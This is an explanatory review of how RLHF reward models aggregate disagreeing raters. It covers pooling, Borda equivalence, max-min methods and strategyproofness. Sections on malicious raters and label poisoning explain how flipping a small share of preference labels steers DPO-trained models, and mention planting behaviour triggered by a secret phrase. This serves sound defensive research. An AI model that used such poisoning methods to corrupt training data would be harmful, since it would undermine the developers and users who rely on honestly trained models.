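# Strategic and Malicious Raters in Reward Learning That Protects Minority Preferences

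## How reward models learn from raters who disagree, and how raters can be dishonest

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. It suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can write down, such as a helpful tone. A developer shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and trains the system to produce more responses like the ones they chose. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as now one part of a longer series of training stages, where it is the main method for fitting a language model to human preferences.

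Training a reward model on raters who disagree requires combining their judgements. Simple pooling tends to drown out small groups. Modelling each rater or group separately restores their influence, but it relies on raters to report their preferences honestly, so a rater who lies, or several who lie together, may gain more influence than their numbers warrant. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine-learned voting and aggregation rules, lists protecting minority values without exposing subgroup models to targeted manipulation as an unsolved problem.

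### From pairs of choices to a policy

Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare pairs of its responses, and when several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to aggregate their answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists aggregation as a separate step. The developer may take a majority vote on each pair or put every choice into one dataset. The developer then uses the aggregated data to train a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, called the reward. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. Researchers call the adjusted model's rule for choosing responses its policy.

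The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A and B have equal rewards, a rater picks A 50% of the time. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and a rater picks A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%. In training, the developer searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1. Raters never state how much better A is, so training estimates the strength of their preference from how consistently they choose, which becomes important when raters lie.

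For the last step, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual objective. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the new policy has drifted from the reference policy, which is the model before this stage, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. The best policy is the reference policy with the probability of each response y multiplied by e^{r(y)/β}, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference policy to increase reward. Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, adjust the policy directly from the raters' choices without a separate reward model, but they make the same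 Bradley-Terry assumption.

### How pooling silences ten raters in a hundred

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and 90 choose A while ten choose B. A pooled reward model, meaning one model fitted to all choices without regard to who made them, gives A a reward ln(90/10), or about 2.2, higher than B's. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters leaned towards A and each picked it nine times in ten, so the fitted model doesn't show that a group of raters prefers B.

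The policy step can then reduce the minority's share further. Suppose the original model produced A and B equally often. With β at 1, the new policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1 and B falls to about 1.2%. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 3.5 billion to 1, so the policy almost never produces the answer the ten raters preferred. A developer who takes a majority vote before fitting the reward model discards those ten raters' preference even earlier, because the dataset then records only a win for A.

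Pooling can also rank options wrongly for the group as a whole. The usual target is social welfare, the average of all raters' true utilities from a policy, where a rater's utility is how well the policy serves that rater. Suppose the ninety prefer A by only 0.5, while the ten prefer B by 5 on the same scale. Averaged over all 100 raters, B is better by 0.05. Under Bradley-Terry, however, the ninety pick A 62% of the time and the ten almost never do, so A wins 56% of all comparisons and the pooled model scores it about 0.24 higher than B. The ten can't outweigh the ninety by preferring B more strongly, because each rater makes only a limited number of choices.

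In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested a standard Bradley-Terry reward model on 500 simulated users, each of whom preferred one of five writing styles. Two styles, academic and business, together had 85% of the users, and three minority styles had 5% each. The model predicted the majority users' choices correctly 78.8% of the time and the minority users' choices 31.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model usually ranked the response minority users disliked above the one they liked. Real people's preferences are less clear-cut than those of the simulated users, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

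To preserve minority preferences, a developer can fit a reward model to each rater, fit one to each group of raters, or change the rule for choosing the policy so that it protects the worst-off. The max-min objective, for example, makes the worst-off rater or group as well off as possible. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model that took the user's identity as an input reached 69.7% accuracy on minority users and kept 78.4% on the majority. Two other personalised methods stayed near 31% and 34% on the minority, so a method can use information about who the rater is and still learn mostly from the majority. A specialist model with extra training on minority data did best for the minority, at 82.7%, but got only 49.4% of the majority's choices right. Group models also need someone to decide who belongs to which group, and a dishonest rater has an interest in that decision.

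### Strategic raters, malicious raters, blocs and duplicate accounts

Everything above assumes that raters are honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. Inattentive raters add noise without any goal, while dishonest raters have a goal that determines how they lie.

A strategic rater misreports their preferences to get a policy closer to what they actually want. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models such a rater as having one reward function but labeling pairs according to another. An and Du write that annotators become strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. Strategic raters have to live with the resulting policy, so they don't want to ruin it. Their natural lie is exaggeration, which is easy under the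 Bradley-Terry model. A rater whose true reward difference in favor of A-like responses is 1 will honestly pick them in about 15 of 20 comparisons. If they pick them in 19 instead, the fitted difference becomes ln 19, or about 2.9, nearly three times the true value, yet no single answer looks false. A pooled model dilutes the four extra choices among everyone else's, whereas a per-rater model treats them as evidence of what this rater wants.

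A malicious rater wants to damage the system or plant a behaviour in it, even if this harms themselves or others. For example, they might train a model to misbehave only when a user types a secret phrase. They usually do this through label poisoning, which means corrupting some of the preference labels so that the trained model misbehaves. Because malicious raters have no stake in a good policy, self-interest doesn't limit which labels they give. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that researchers study malicious and strategic raters with different tools. Those who study poisoning typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and try to limit the damage, while those who study strategic raters ask what people gain by lying and try to remove that gain.

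A bloc is several strategic or malicious raters who coordinate their reports. By telling the same lie about the same prompts, they can imitate a genuine minority. For example, if the developer groups raters by how they label, ten coordinated raters can form their own group, which a lone liar could not do.

One person with ten accounts can do all of that without persuading anyone. Duplicate accounts also distort the count of raters, since ten of them among ninety honest raters look like a tenth of the population but represent one person in 91. A developer who contracts professional annotators has some idea of who they are. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from the preferences of unvetted users instead, in which case the developer knows much less about who is behind each account.

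### Strategyproofness and outsized influence

A method is strategyproof if no single rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues state this in symbols. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the utility that rater i gets from policy π. Let $D_i^*$ be the labels rater i gives when truthful, $\tilde{D}_i$ the labels the same rater gives when lying, and $D_{-i}$ the labels of everybody else. Write $\hat{\pi}(D)$ for the policy that the method produces from data D. The method is strategyproof if, for every rater, every lie and every set of labels from the others,

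$$\mathbb{E}\left[ J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*, D_{-i})) \right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[ J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})) \right]$$

The expectation averages over chance in the labels, because under Bradley-Terry even a truthful rater who prefers A will sometimes pick B. The approximate form allows a small gain. A method is ε-strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ J_i(\hat{\pi}(D_i^*, D_{-i})) \right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[ J_i(\hat{\pi}(\tilde{D}_i, D_{-i})) \right] - \varepsilon$$

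Here ε is the most a rater can gain by lying, measured in the rater's own utility. A bound of 0.01 is reassuring if utilities range from 0 to 1, but it rules out nothing if they range from 0 to 0.01.

Strict strategyproofness substantially reduces social welfare, and most work aims for weaker guarantees. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the strict property as typically too restrictive. It proves a bound on how much a whole group can gain by misreporting, where the group's utility is the probability that the policy assigns to its favourite response.

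Strategyproofness ensures only that no single rater can gain by lying. A group of raters who coordinate their lies may still gain, even if none of them could gain alone. Strategyproofness also offers little protection against malice. If a rater truly prefers a broken model, a strategyproof method guarantees that the rater does best by reporting that preference faithfully, but it doesn't limit the harm the report causes.

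That harm needs a separate measure. A rater or bloc has outsized influence when its effect on the policy is larger than its share of the rater population. In the example above with β at 1, ten raters in a hundred got their response 10% of the time, which matched their share. If they had got it half the time, their influence would have been five times their share. Outsized influence doesn't prove dishonesty, because a rule that protects the worst-off is often designed to give a small group more influence than its share. But a dishonest group can exploit the same rule.

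### A bloc of ten among a hundred

A fixed case, in which ten of 100 raters form a bloc, makes very different methods comparable. For each method, the questions are what the bloc gets if its members are an honest minority, what it gets by lying, and what it can do if it only wants to cause harm.

Suppose ten of a hundred raters get their preferred response 10% of the time when they are honest, and 30% of the time when they coordinate a lie. The lie gains them 20 percentage points and leaves them with three times their share. To measure harm, we can add a response C that none of the other ninety raters wants and test how often the bloc can make the policy produce it. These measures only make sense together, because a method that ignores the ten raters is perfectly safe against their lies and malice but fails to protect them as a minority. The comparison should also include how much protection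 gives up of what the other ninety prefer, even when everyone is honest.

### When an unusual rating is an error and when it is a vote

Suppose ten raters mark a response as harmful and ninety let it pass. A majority vote overrules the ten, whatever their reasons. They may be lying, but there are more ordinary explanations. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) separates three: the raters misunderstood the task, the instructions were vague, or the raters hold different values. Misunderstanding calls for better training, vague instructions call for clearer wording, and a difference in values calls for a decision about whose view should count.

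How much a dissenting rating should count depends on why the developer consulted the raters. Coyne distinguishes raters who serve as evidence from raters who serve as authorities. Raters who serve as evidence help establish a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. A lone dissenter on such a question has probably made a mistake, so discounting the rating is reasonable. (Raters can also be evidence of what a community thinks, in which case the developer should measure the spread of opinion.) Raters who serve as authorities settle a question because they are a representative sample of the public, acting as a "mini-legislature". Coyne's example is whether a model should take a stance on a disputed election. Each rating on such a question is a vote, so a developer who deletes a dissenting one as an outlier disenfranchises the rater.

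Developers have also used raters as stand-ins for themselves. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, it used 75% agreement with its own researchers as a soft cut-off for selecting raters. A minority has no special claim in such a system. By contrast, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, choose raters by a lottery with demographic quotas, as organisers do for a citizens' assembly. This closely fits the authority view. Coyne objects to mixing these roles, because it makes little sense to recruit people as representatives and then remove them for disagreeing.

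Data can help tell mistakes from differences in values. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, highlighting the words that justified their label. If the dissenters had misread the posts, they would probably have highlighted different words. On posts where the dispute was between hateful and offensive, 73.1% of the pairs of raters who disagreed highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some highlighted exactly the same ones. Most of this dissent looks like a difference in where raters draw the line between offensive and hateful, although Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three raters per post, any two-to-one split could still be a misreading. Discarding dissent can also make a model less safe. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025),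 in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that training on all of them reduced toxicity roughly 53% more than training on majority votes.

By contrast, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings express no settled preference, and reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. None of these tests was designed to catch liars, and a careful liar would pass them. A rater pretending to be a sincere dissenter can highlight the right words. Raters who exaggerate are more consistent than honest raters, so a filter for inconsistency would keep the exaggerators and might remove the honest raters.

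Whether a developer can discard dishonest ratings also depends on whether raters provide evidence or hold authority. If they provide evidence, as witnesses do, a false rating is false testimony, and the developer loses nothing by discarding it. If they hold authority, as voters do, the case is less clear, because ten real people who coordinate and vote tactically are still ten voters, and election rules allow this. Ten accounts with one owner have no claim to count as ten voters, because on Coyne's view raters have authority only as a random or representative sample of the public, and nine of these accounts represent nobody.

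## The pooled reward model: how much a dishonest rater can do when no one is modelled separately

A pooled reward model dilutes each rater's influence. Ten raters in a hundred supply about a tenth of the labels, whether they are honest or not, and the model doesn't track who gave which label. This makes pooling the natural baseline for methods that give small groups more weight. But dilution protects less than the raters' small share of the labels suggests, because a small change in the labels can cause a large change in the policy.

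### Pooled rewards rank responses by average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. This is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every candidate placed below it. With pairwise comparisons, the Borda count of a response is its average win rate:

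$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and p(a,b) is the share of raters' choices between a and b that a wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that training sets the rewards so that each response's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction for the penalty that keeps rewards finite. A response that wins more often overall therefore gets a higher reward, whichever opponents it beat, so the two orders agree.

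The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores. Real datasets meet none of these conditions exactly, but the learned rewards closely followed the Borda count in a small synthetic experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

A rater's contribution to a response's Borda count is the response's percentile in that rater's own ranking. This limits how much a rater can gain from a strong preference, as with the ten raters whose strong preference lost to the weak preference of the other ninety. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility if raters' disagreements behave like random noise of the same kind on every response. When they don't, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover that order.

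### How 11 raters in 100 change the winner

Voters can sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting, and pooled reward models have the same problem. Suppose 55 raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, A, C. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A beats B by 155 to 145. If 11 of the 45 falsely rank A below C, A's score drops to 144 and B wins.

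| | Everyone honest | 11 raters put A last |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 |
| A against C | 100 to 0 | 89 to 11 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| Total for A | 155 | 144 |
| Total for B | 145 | 145 |
| Total for C | 0 | 11 |

B now wins by a point. The 11 raters told the truth about A and B, the pair they care about, and lied only about A and C. A developer who looked for suspicious votes between A and B would find none. Ten liars, as many as were in the bloc in the fixed case, would have produced a tie at 145.

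The effect on the policy depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards to the honest votes puts A about 0.20 above B, but after the lie A is about 0.02 below B. If the original model produced the three responses equally often and β is 0.1, A's share of the output falls from 88% to about 45%, and B gains nearly all of the share that A loses.

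Fewer raters need to lie when there are more responses to judge. Suppose the raters judge 11 poor responses instead of just C, and everyone honestly places all 11 below A and B. A then leads B by 1,155 points to 1,145. If a single rater falsely puts A at the bottom, A loses 11 points and B wins by 1,145 to 1,144. A's win rate against each poor response only drops from 100% to 99%. This is a worst case, since it needs a close race and a rater who judges every pair. In practice each rater labels a small part of a large dataset, which leaves a lone liar fewer chances to bury a response, though a bloc of liars has more.

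### A pooled model behaves like a randomly drawn rater

A second result makes pooling look much safer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) studied a model that answers queries, each a choice between two options, such as two responses to a prompt. They proved that a pooled model gives every rater the same expected welfare as a lottery that, for each query, draws one of the raters who labelled it and follows that rater's choice. The result requires that the model meets the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses.

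An honest minority of ten in a hundred therefore decides about a tenth of the queries. That share is proportional to its size but ignores how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees, such a lottery achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible social welfare. They found no loss on that scale in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But on the chatbot data, collected from 2,387 annotators, the pooled model left some annotators worse off than if it had picked between the responses at random.

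The lottery also explains why lying fails when raters choose without noise, meaning that a rater who prefers A always picks A. A vote matters only if the lottery draws the rater who cast it. An honest vote then produces the response the rater prefers, and a false vote produces the other one. Lying can only hurt the rater, so pooling is strategyproof in this case, in the sense defined earlier.

This argument fails when raters' choices are noisy. A rater who mildly prefers A sometimes picks B, and if the lottery draws this rater, the model may then produce B. The rater would do better by always voting for A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that whatever strength of preference a rater claims, claiming a stronger one would help the rater more, so no report is the best one.

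If the ten raters in the bloc would honestly pick A 60% of the time but agree to pick it every time, each picks A 40 percentage points more often. Because they are a tenth of the raters, the pooled frequency rises by 4 points. Raters with clear preferences have less room to exaggerate, so a bloc whose members honestly pick A 95% of the time can add only half a point.

The same formulas show how little any one rater gains. A rater whose true reward difference on a query is d can raise their own utility by at most

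$$\frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{d}{1 + e^{d}}$$

where n is the number of raters and all of them carry equal weight. The second factor never exceeds about 0.28, a value it reaches when the rater honestly picks the preferred response 78% of the time. With 100 raters, pooling is therefore ε-strategyproof with ε at about 0.003, on a scale where a difference of 1 means picking the better response 73% of the time. Ten raters with the same preferences who exaggerate together can each gain up to 0.03.

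These bounds assume that the model chooses A as often as the fitted rewards predict, which corresponds to β = 1. A smaller β magnifies small shifts wherever the other raters are divided. If the other ninety pick A 48% of the time, the bloc's exaggeration moves the pooled frequency from 49.2% to 53.2%. With β = 0.1 and a model that started out neutral, this raises the policy's rate of producing A from 42% to 78%. If the other ninety pick A only 10% of the time, the same 4-point shift makes almost no difference, because the policy produces A less than once in a million answers with or without the exaggeration.

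If ten malicious raters always vote for a harmful response that the other ninety reject, pooling with a small β overrides their votes for the same reason that it overrides those of an honest minority of ten.

But the lottery draws only from raters who labelled the query. On an obscure topic where the bloc supplied half the labels, the bloc decides half the outcomes. The strategyproofness result assumes that each rater's weight on each query is fixed in advance. That is reasonable when a developer assigns the work, but much less so when users choose what to rate and can concentrate on the topics they want to control.

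### Why the same lie pays in one case and fails in the other

The raters in the Borda example chose without noise and still gained by lying. This doesn't contradict the lottery result, because the two results concern different sets of choices. The policy in the Borda example picks one response out of three, whereas the model in the lottery result chooses from one pair at a time, and every pair the raters judged comes up again in use.

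The 11 liars do badly by the second standard. After their lie, a model that follows the fitted rewards picks B over A about 50.5% of the time, up from 45%. It also picks C over B about 5.5% of the time, which it never did before. These changes cancel out for B, which appears exactly as often as it would have if everyone had been honest. The only net change is that C replaces A in some answers, which leaves the liars worse off because they prefer A to C.

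The liars escape this penalty for their false votes for C when the policy can choose among all three responses and β is small, because C's reward is still far below the other two and the policy almost never produces it. A small β has the same effect even if the policy only chooses between pairs of responses. It then picks B over A 55% of the time instead of 12%, and C still loses nearly always.

Which result applies therefore depends on the system. The lottery result fits a program that chooses between two candidates for a donated kidney with probabilities that match the split among its raters. A chatbot can give an enormous number of answers, and its developer has usually trained it to favour high rewards, so the Borda result is the better guide to what a dishonest rater could do.

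### Near-duplicate responses skew the reward without any lies

Because a response's reward depends on its average win rate, it also depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer B to A, 70 prefer B to C and 80 prefer A to C. B wins 130 comparisons and A wins 120, so B gets the higher reward. Now suppose the program that generates the responses produces two more versions of C with a few words changed. B's wins rise to 60 + 3 × 70 = 270, and A's rise to 40 + 3 × 80 = 280. A now gets the higher reward, although no rater changed their mind and most still prefer B to A.

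Voting theorists call such duplicates clones, and they call a rule independent of clones if adding them can't change the winner. The Borda count fails this test. Procaccia and colleagues extend the idea to responses that are merely similar, and require that adding one not change the learned rewards much. They prove that the standard reward fit fails this requirement too. The problem is likely in practice, because language models generate most of the responses that raters compare and often produce several that are nearly the same.

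As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues give each response less weight the more it resembles others in the dataset. If the three versions of C each count for a third, the totals return to 130 and 120. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to near-duplicates. In an experiment on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the raters, adding clones changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

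Weighting also makes some lies harder. In the example where one rater ranked A below 11 poor responses, the lie worked because there were 11 of them. If they were all versions of the same answer, the weighted fit would count them as one, and it would again take 11 liars to change the winner. Weighting would not help if the 11 bad answers were all different. It also does not deal with duplicate accounts, because the weights come from comparing the responses with one another, not from who rated them.

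### How many false labels it takes to steer a model

Experiments on label poisoning usually give the attacker more freedom than a bloc of raters would have. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, simulated an attacker who sees the whole dataset and chooses which labels to reverse, but can't alter the responses. The attacker tried to make the model's answers longer, a change that is harmless and easy to measure. The researchers trained three open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Reversing 5% of the labels made answers 25% to 44% longer on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 55% to 163% longer on one of about 161,000.

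Kusaka and colleagues looked for smaller sets of flips that would have the same effect, and found sets with 8% to 30% fewer flips. With these smaller sets, answers were still 27% to 127% longer than those of a model trained on clean data. Fewer flips can be enough because, when a dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, different sets of labels can push training in the same direction. They found no smaller set for a third dataset, which had only 3,820 comparisons.

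Ten raters who supply a tenth of the labels control twice as many as this attack used. But they label only the comparisons they receive, so they can't pick the most useful ones from the entire dataset. The 5% figure applies to well-chosen flips, and a bloc may need more. The bloc would also be hard to recognise, since ten people who sincerely liked long answers would give many of the same labels.

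Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a minimum for DPO with a simplified type of policy. The number of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where g is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data, taken at the policy the attacker wants. It measures how hard the honest labels pull away from that policy. Each flip can offset at most 2β of this pull. Because g is a sum over all the comparisons, it tends to grow with the dataset, so an attacker generally needs a certain share of the labels rather than a fixed number. Some target policies are out of reach however many labels the attacker reverses.

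An attacker might instead add new comparisons. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many would be enough to impose a chosen policy, and found that the number grows in proportion to the size of the clean dataset. This is an upper bound on the number an attacker needs, and far fewer might be enough. Yang and colleagues nevertheless cite it as showing that an attacker must add a great many. Nika and colleagues also derive a lower bound for DPO, but its formula subtracts the size of the clean dataset, so for a large dataset the bound can be negative and rule out nothing. Their comparison of DPO with RLHF that uses a reward model suggests that DPO's relative resistance increases as the attacker's target gets further from the original model.

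The researchers designed the attacks themselves in all of these studies, so the results show what false labels could do, but not how often raters coordinate in practice.

### What robust training recovers

A developer who can't tell which labels are false can still limit the damage any label could do. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) do this by trimming, which drops the comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped. A softer version gives those comparisons less weight instead. The developer can calculate the effect before training because, for the simplified policies in the paper, it depends only on how different the two responses are.

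They tested both on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit with 30% of the labels reversed, which they call a severe stress test. They measured the damage as the KL divergence between the resulting policy and one trained on clean labels. When the attacker reversed the labels with the largest potential effect, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. Trimming helped much less against an attacker who chose which labels to reverse in order to reach a particular policy. Trimming combined with a penalty on large changes to the policy brought the divergence to 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone.

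Trimming also has drawbacks when few or no labels are false. The developer has to guess the maximum number of false labels. Guessing too low voids the guarantee, and guessing too high throws away good data. In further tests on three datasets, Yang and colleagues found that the penalised versions beat ordinary DPO when the attacker had reversed 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than the attack. A bloc of ten raters in a hundred falls below that range even if it lies on every comparison.

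For an honest minority, trimming is no better than ordinary pooling and may be worse. It removes comparisons between very different responses, where people with unusual preferences have the most to express. The defence aims to match a pooled policy trained on clean labels, so even if it worked perfectly, the resulting policy would still override the minority's preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep all the labels and make disagreement visible. Their reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of one, and the range is wide where raters' choices conflict. It needs no information about who the raters are. They tried it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. When they scored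 each response by the bottom 1% of its range, this fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Their experiment had no dishonest raters, and scoring by the bottom of the range would favour a bloc of them. If ten raters in a hundred consistently condemn a response, they can pull down its lowest scores even when the other ninety like it. This is useful protection if the ten have noticed a real harm, but it also lets ten dishonest raters come close to vetoing the response.

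## The max-min method: protecting the worst-off group

The max-min method sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each, and trains the policy for whichever group is worst off. Unlike pooling, which gives a small group little influence, it ignores group size. An honest minority of ten raters in a hundred therefore counts as much as the other ninety, but a bloc of dishonest raters can gain the same influence if it passes for a minority.

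### From clusters of raters to a max-min policy

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start by proving that a pooled reward model must misrepresent a distinctive group. If η is the group's share of the raters, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and the group's own is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}$$

Here ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, and D is the maximum size of the features that describe a response. For the same ε, the bound is nine times as large for a group containing a tenth of the raters as for the group containing the other nine-tenths.

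Their method requires a record of which labels came from the same rater, but no other information about the raters. The developer chooses the number of groups in advance and starts with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between assigning each rater to the reward model that makes the rater's recorded choices most probable and refitting each model to the choices of its assigned raters. The assignment can be clear even when the models differ only slightly. If one model gives each of a rater's 20 choices a probability of 60% and another gives each 50%, the full set of choices is 38 times more probable under the first.

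When the groups have settled, the developer looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r_u(y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r_u is the reward model of group u. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward. The number of raters in a group appears nowhere in the formula.

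### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. The pooled policy wrote positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. These two preferences were easy to reconcile, since a review can satisfy both.

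They then used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating raters who had assigned preferences. A reward model trained on both groups' pooled data correctly predicted one group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when the other group outnumbered it ten to one. For one pair of groups, the max-min policy's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. For a policy trained on pooled ten-to-one data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

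That comparison may make the method look better than it is. The algorithm sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but the 60 training users were split evenly between two groups, so the result doesn't show that it can find ten raters among a hundred. A pooled policy trained on an even split scored 56.0% and 52.0%, so the max-min policy was ahead by 1.5 and 8 points, on only 50 test prompts.

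Later results for MaxMin-RLHF are weaker. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, trained a separate policy for each of three goals (helpful, harmless and humorous answers) and multiplied the policies' probabilities together, with weights chosen to solve the max-min problem. This avoids a further round of reinforcement learning. With β at 0.5, the combined policy's lowest win rate against the original model on any goal was 53.1%. MaxMin-RLHF's lowest was 46.1%, so it did worse than the original model on that goal. Averaging the three models' parameters with equal weights also beat MaxMin-RLHF, with a lowest win rate of 50.0%. The max-min objective protects whichever group is worst off according to the learned reward models, so a group whose reward model is poor may benefit little.

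Other researchers have softened the rule by adjusting each group's weight during training. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) bases the weight on how well the model has performed for that group so far. In tests with a two-billion-parameter model and international survey data, this gave the most even results across groups and a competitive score for the worst-off one. *APPA* (2026) also adapts the weights and reports the worst-off group's score alongside the average. Both use federated training, in which groups keep their data and send only results to a central server. If poor past scores give a group more weight, a group that can understate its scores has a reason to do so.

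### How one rater gains by claiming to be harmed

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof with an example of two raters and two responses, a and b. Each response has two numbers, (1/2, 1/2) for a and (3/4, 0) for b, and each rater's utility is a weighted sum of them. Rater 1 has weights (1, 0), so cares only about the first number. Rater 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2).

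| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Worst-off rater if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Rater 1's utility as falsely reported | 0 | 3/4 |
| Worst-off rater after the lie | 0 | 3/8 |

If both raters are honest, the method chooses a. If rater 1 instead labels as if their weights were (1, −1), pretending to strongly dislike the second number, response a appears to give them no utility. The method then chooses b, and rater 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

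This calculation assumes that the policy must always produce the same response. If it can alternate, the same lie makes it produce b four times in seven, which gives rater 1 a utility of 9/14, or about 0.64. A stronger lie, reporting (1, −9), recovers most of the lost utility by raising the share of b to 92% and rater 1's utility to about 0.73.

The lie removes the protection that the max-min method is meant to provide, and rater 2's utility drops from 1/2 to 3/8. Social welfare rises from 1/2 to 9/16, because the max-min policy under honest reporting gave up some average utility to protect rater 2.

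### Ten raters can get half the answers, or all of them

In the fixed case, ninety raters want response A and a bloc of ten wants B. Suppose the algorithm puts the bloc in its own group, and each rater's utility is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. If the policy produces B with probability p, the bloc's utility is p and everyone else's is 1 − p. The max-min method maximizes the smaller of the two, so it sets p to 1/2. (This calculation and those below ignore the penalty for drifting from the original model unless stated otherwise.) Ten honest raters therefore get their preferred response half the time, which is five times their share of the raters, and social welfare falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

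The bloc could do even better if it could report that A harms it, with a utility of −1, and that B gives it a utility of 0. Its reported utility would then be −(1 − p), which is never above zero, while the utility of the other ninety would never be below zero. The bloc would remain the worst-off group until p reached 1, so the policy would always produce B.

But raters only compare responses, and comparisons can't distinguish the two reports. In both, B is better than A by 1, so the bloc picks B about 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choice probabilities, so no number of comparisons can show whether B delights the group or A injures it.

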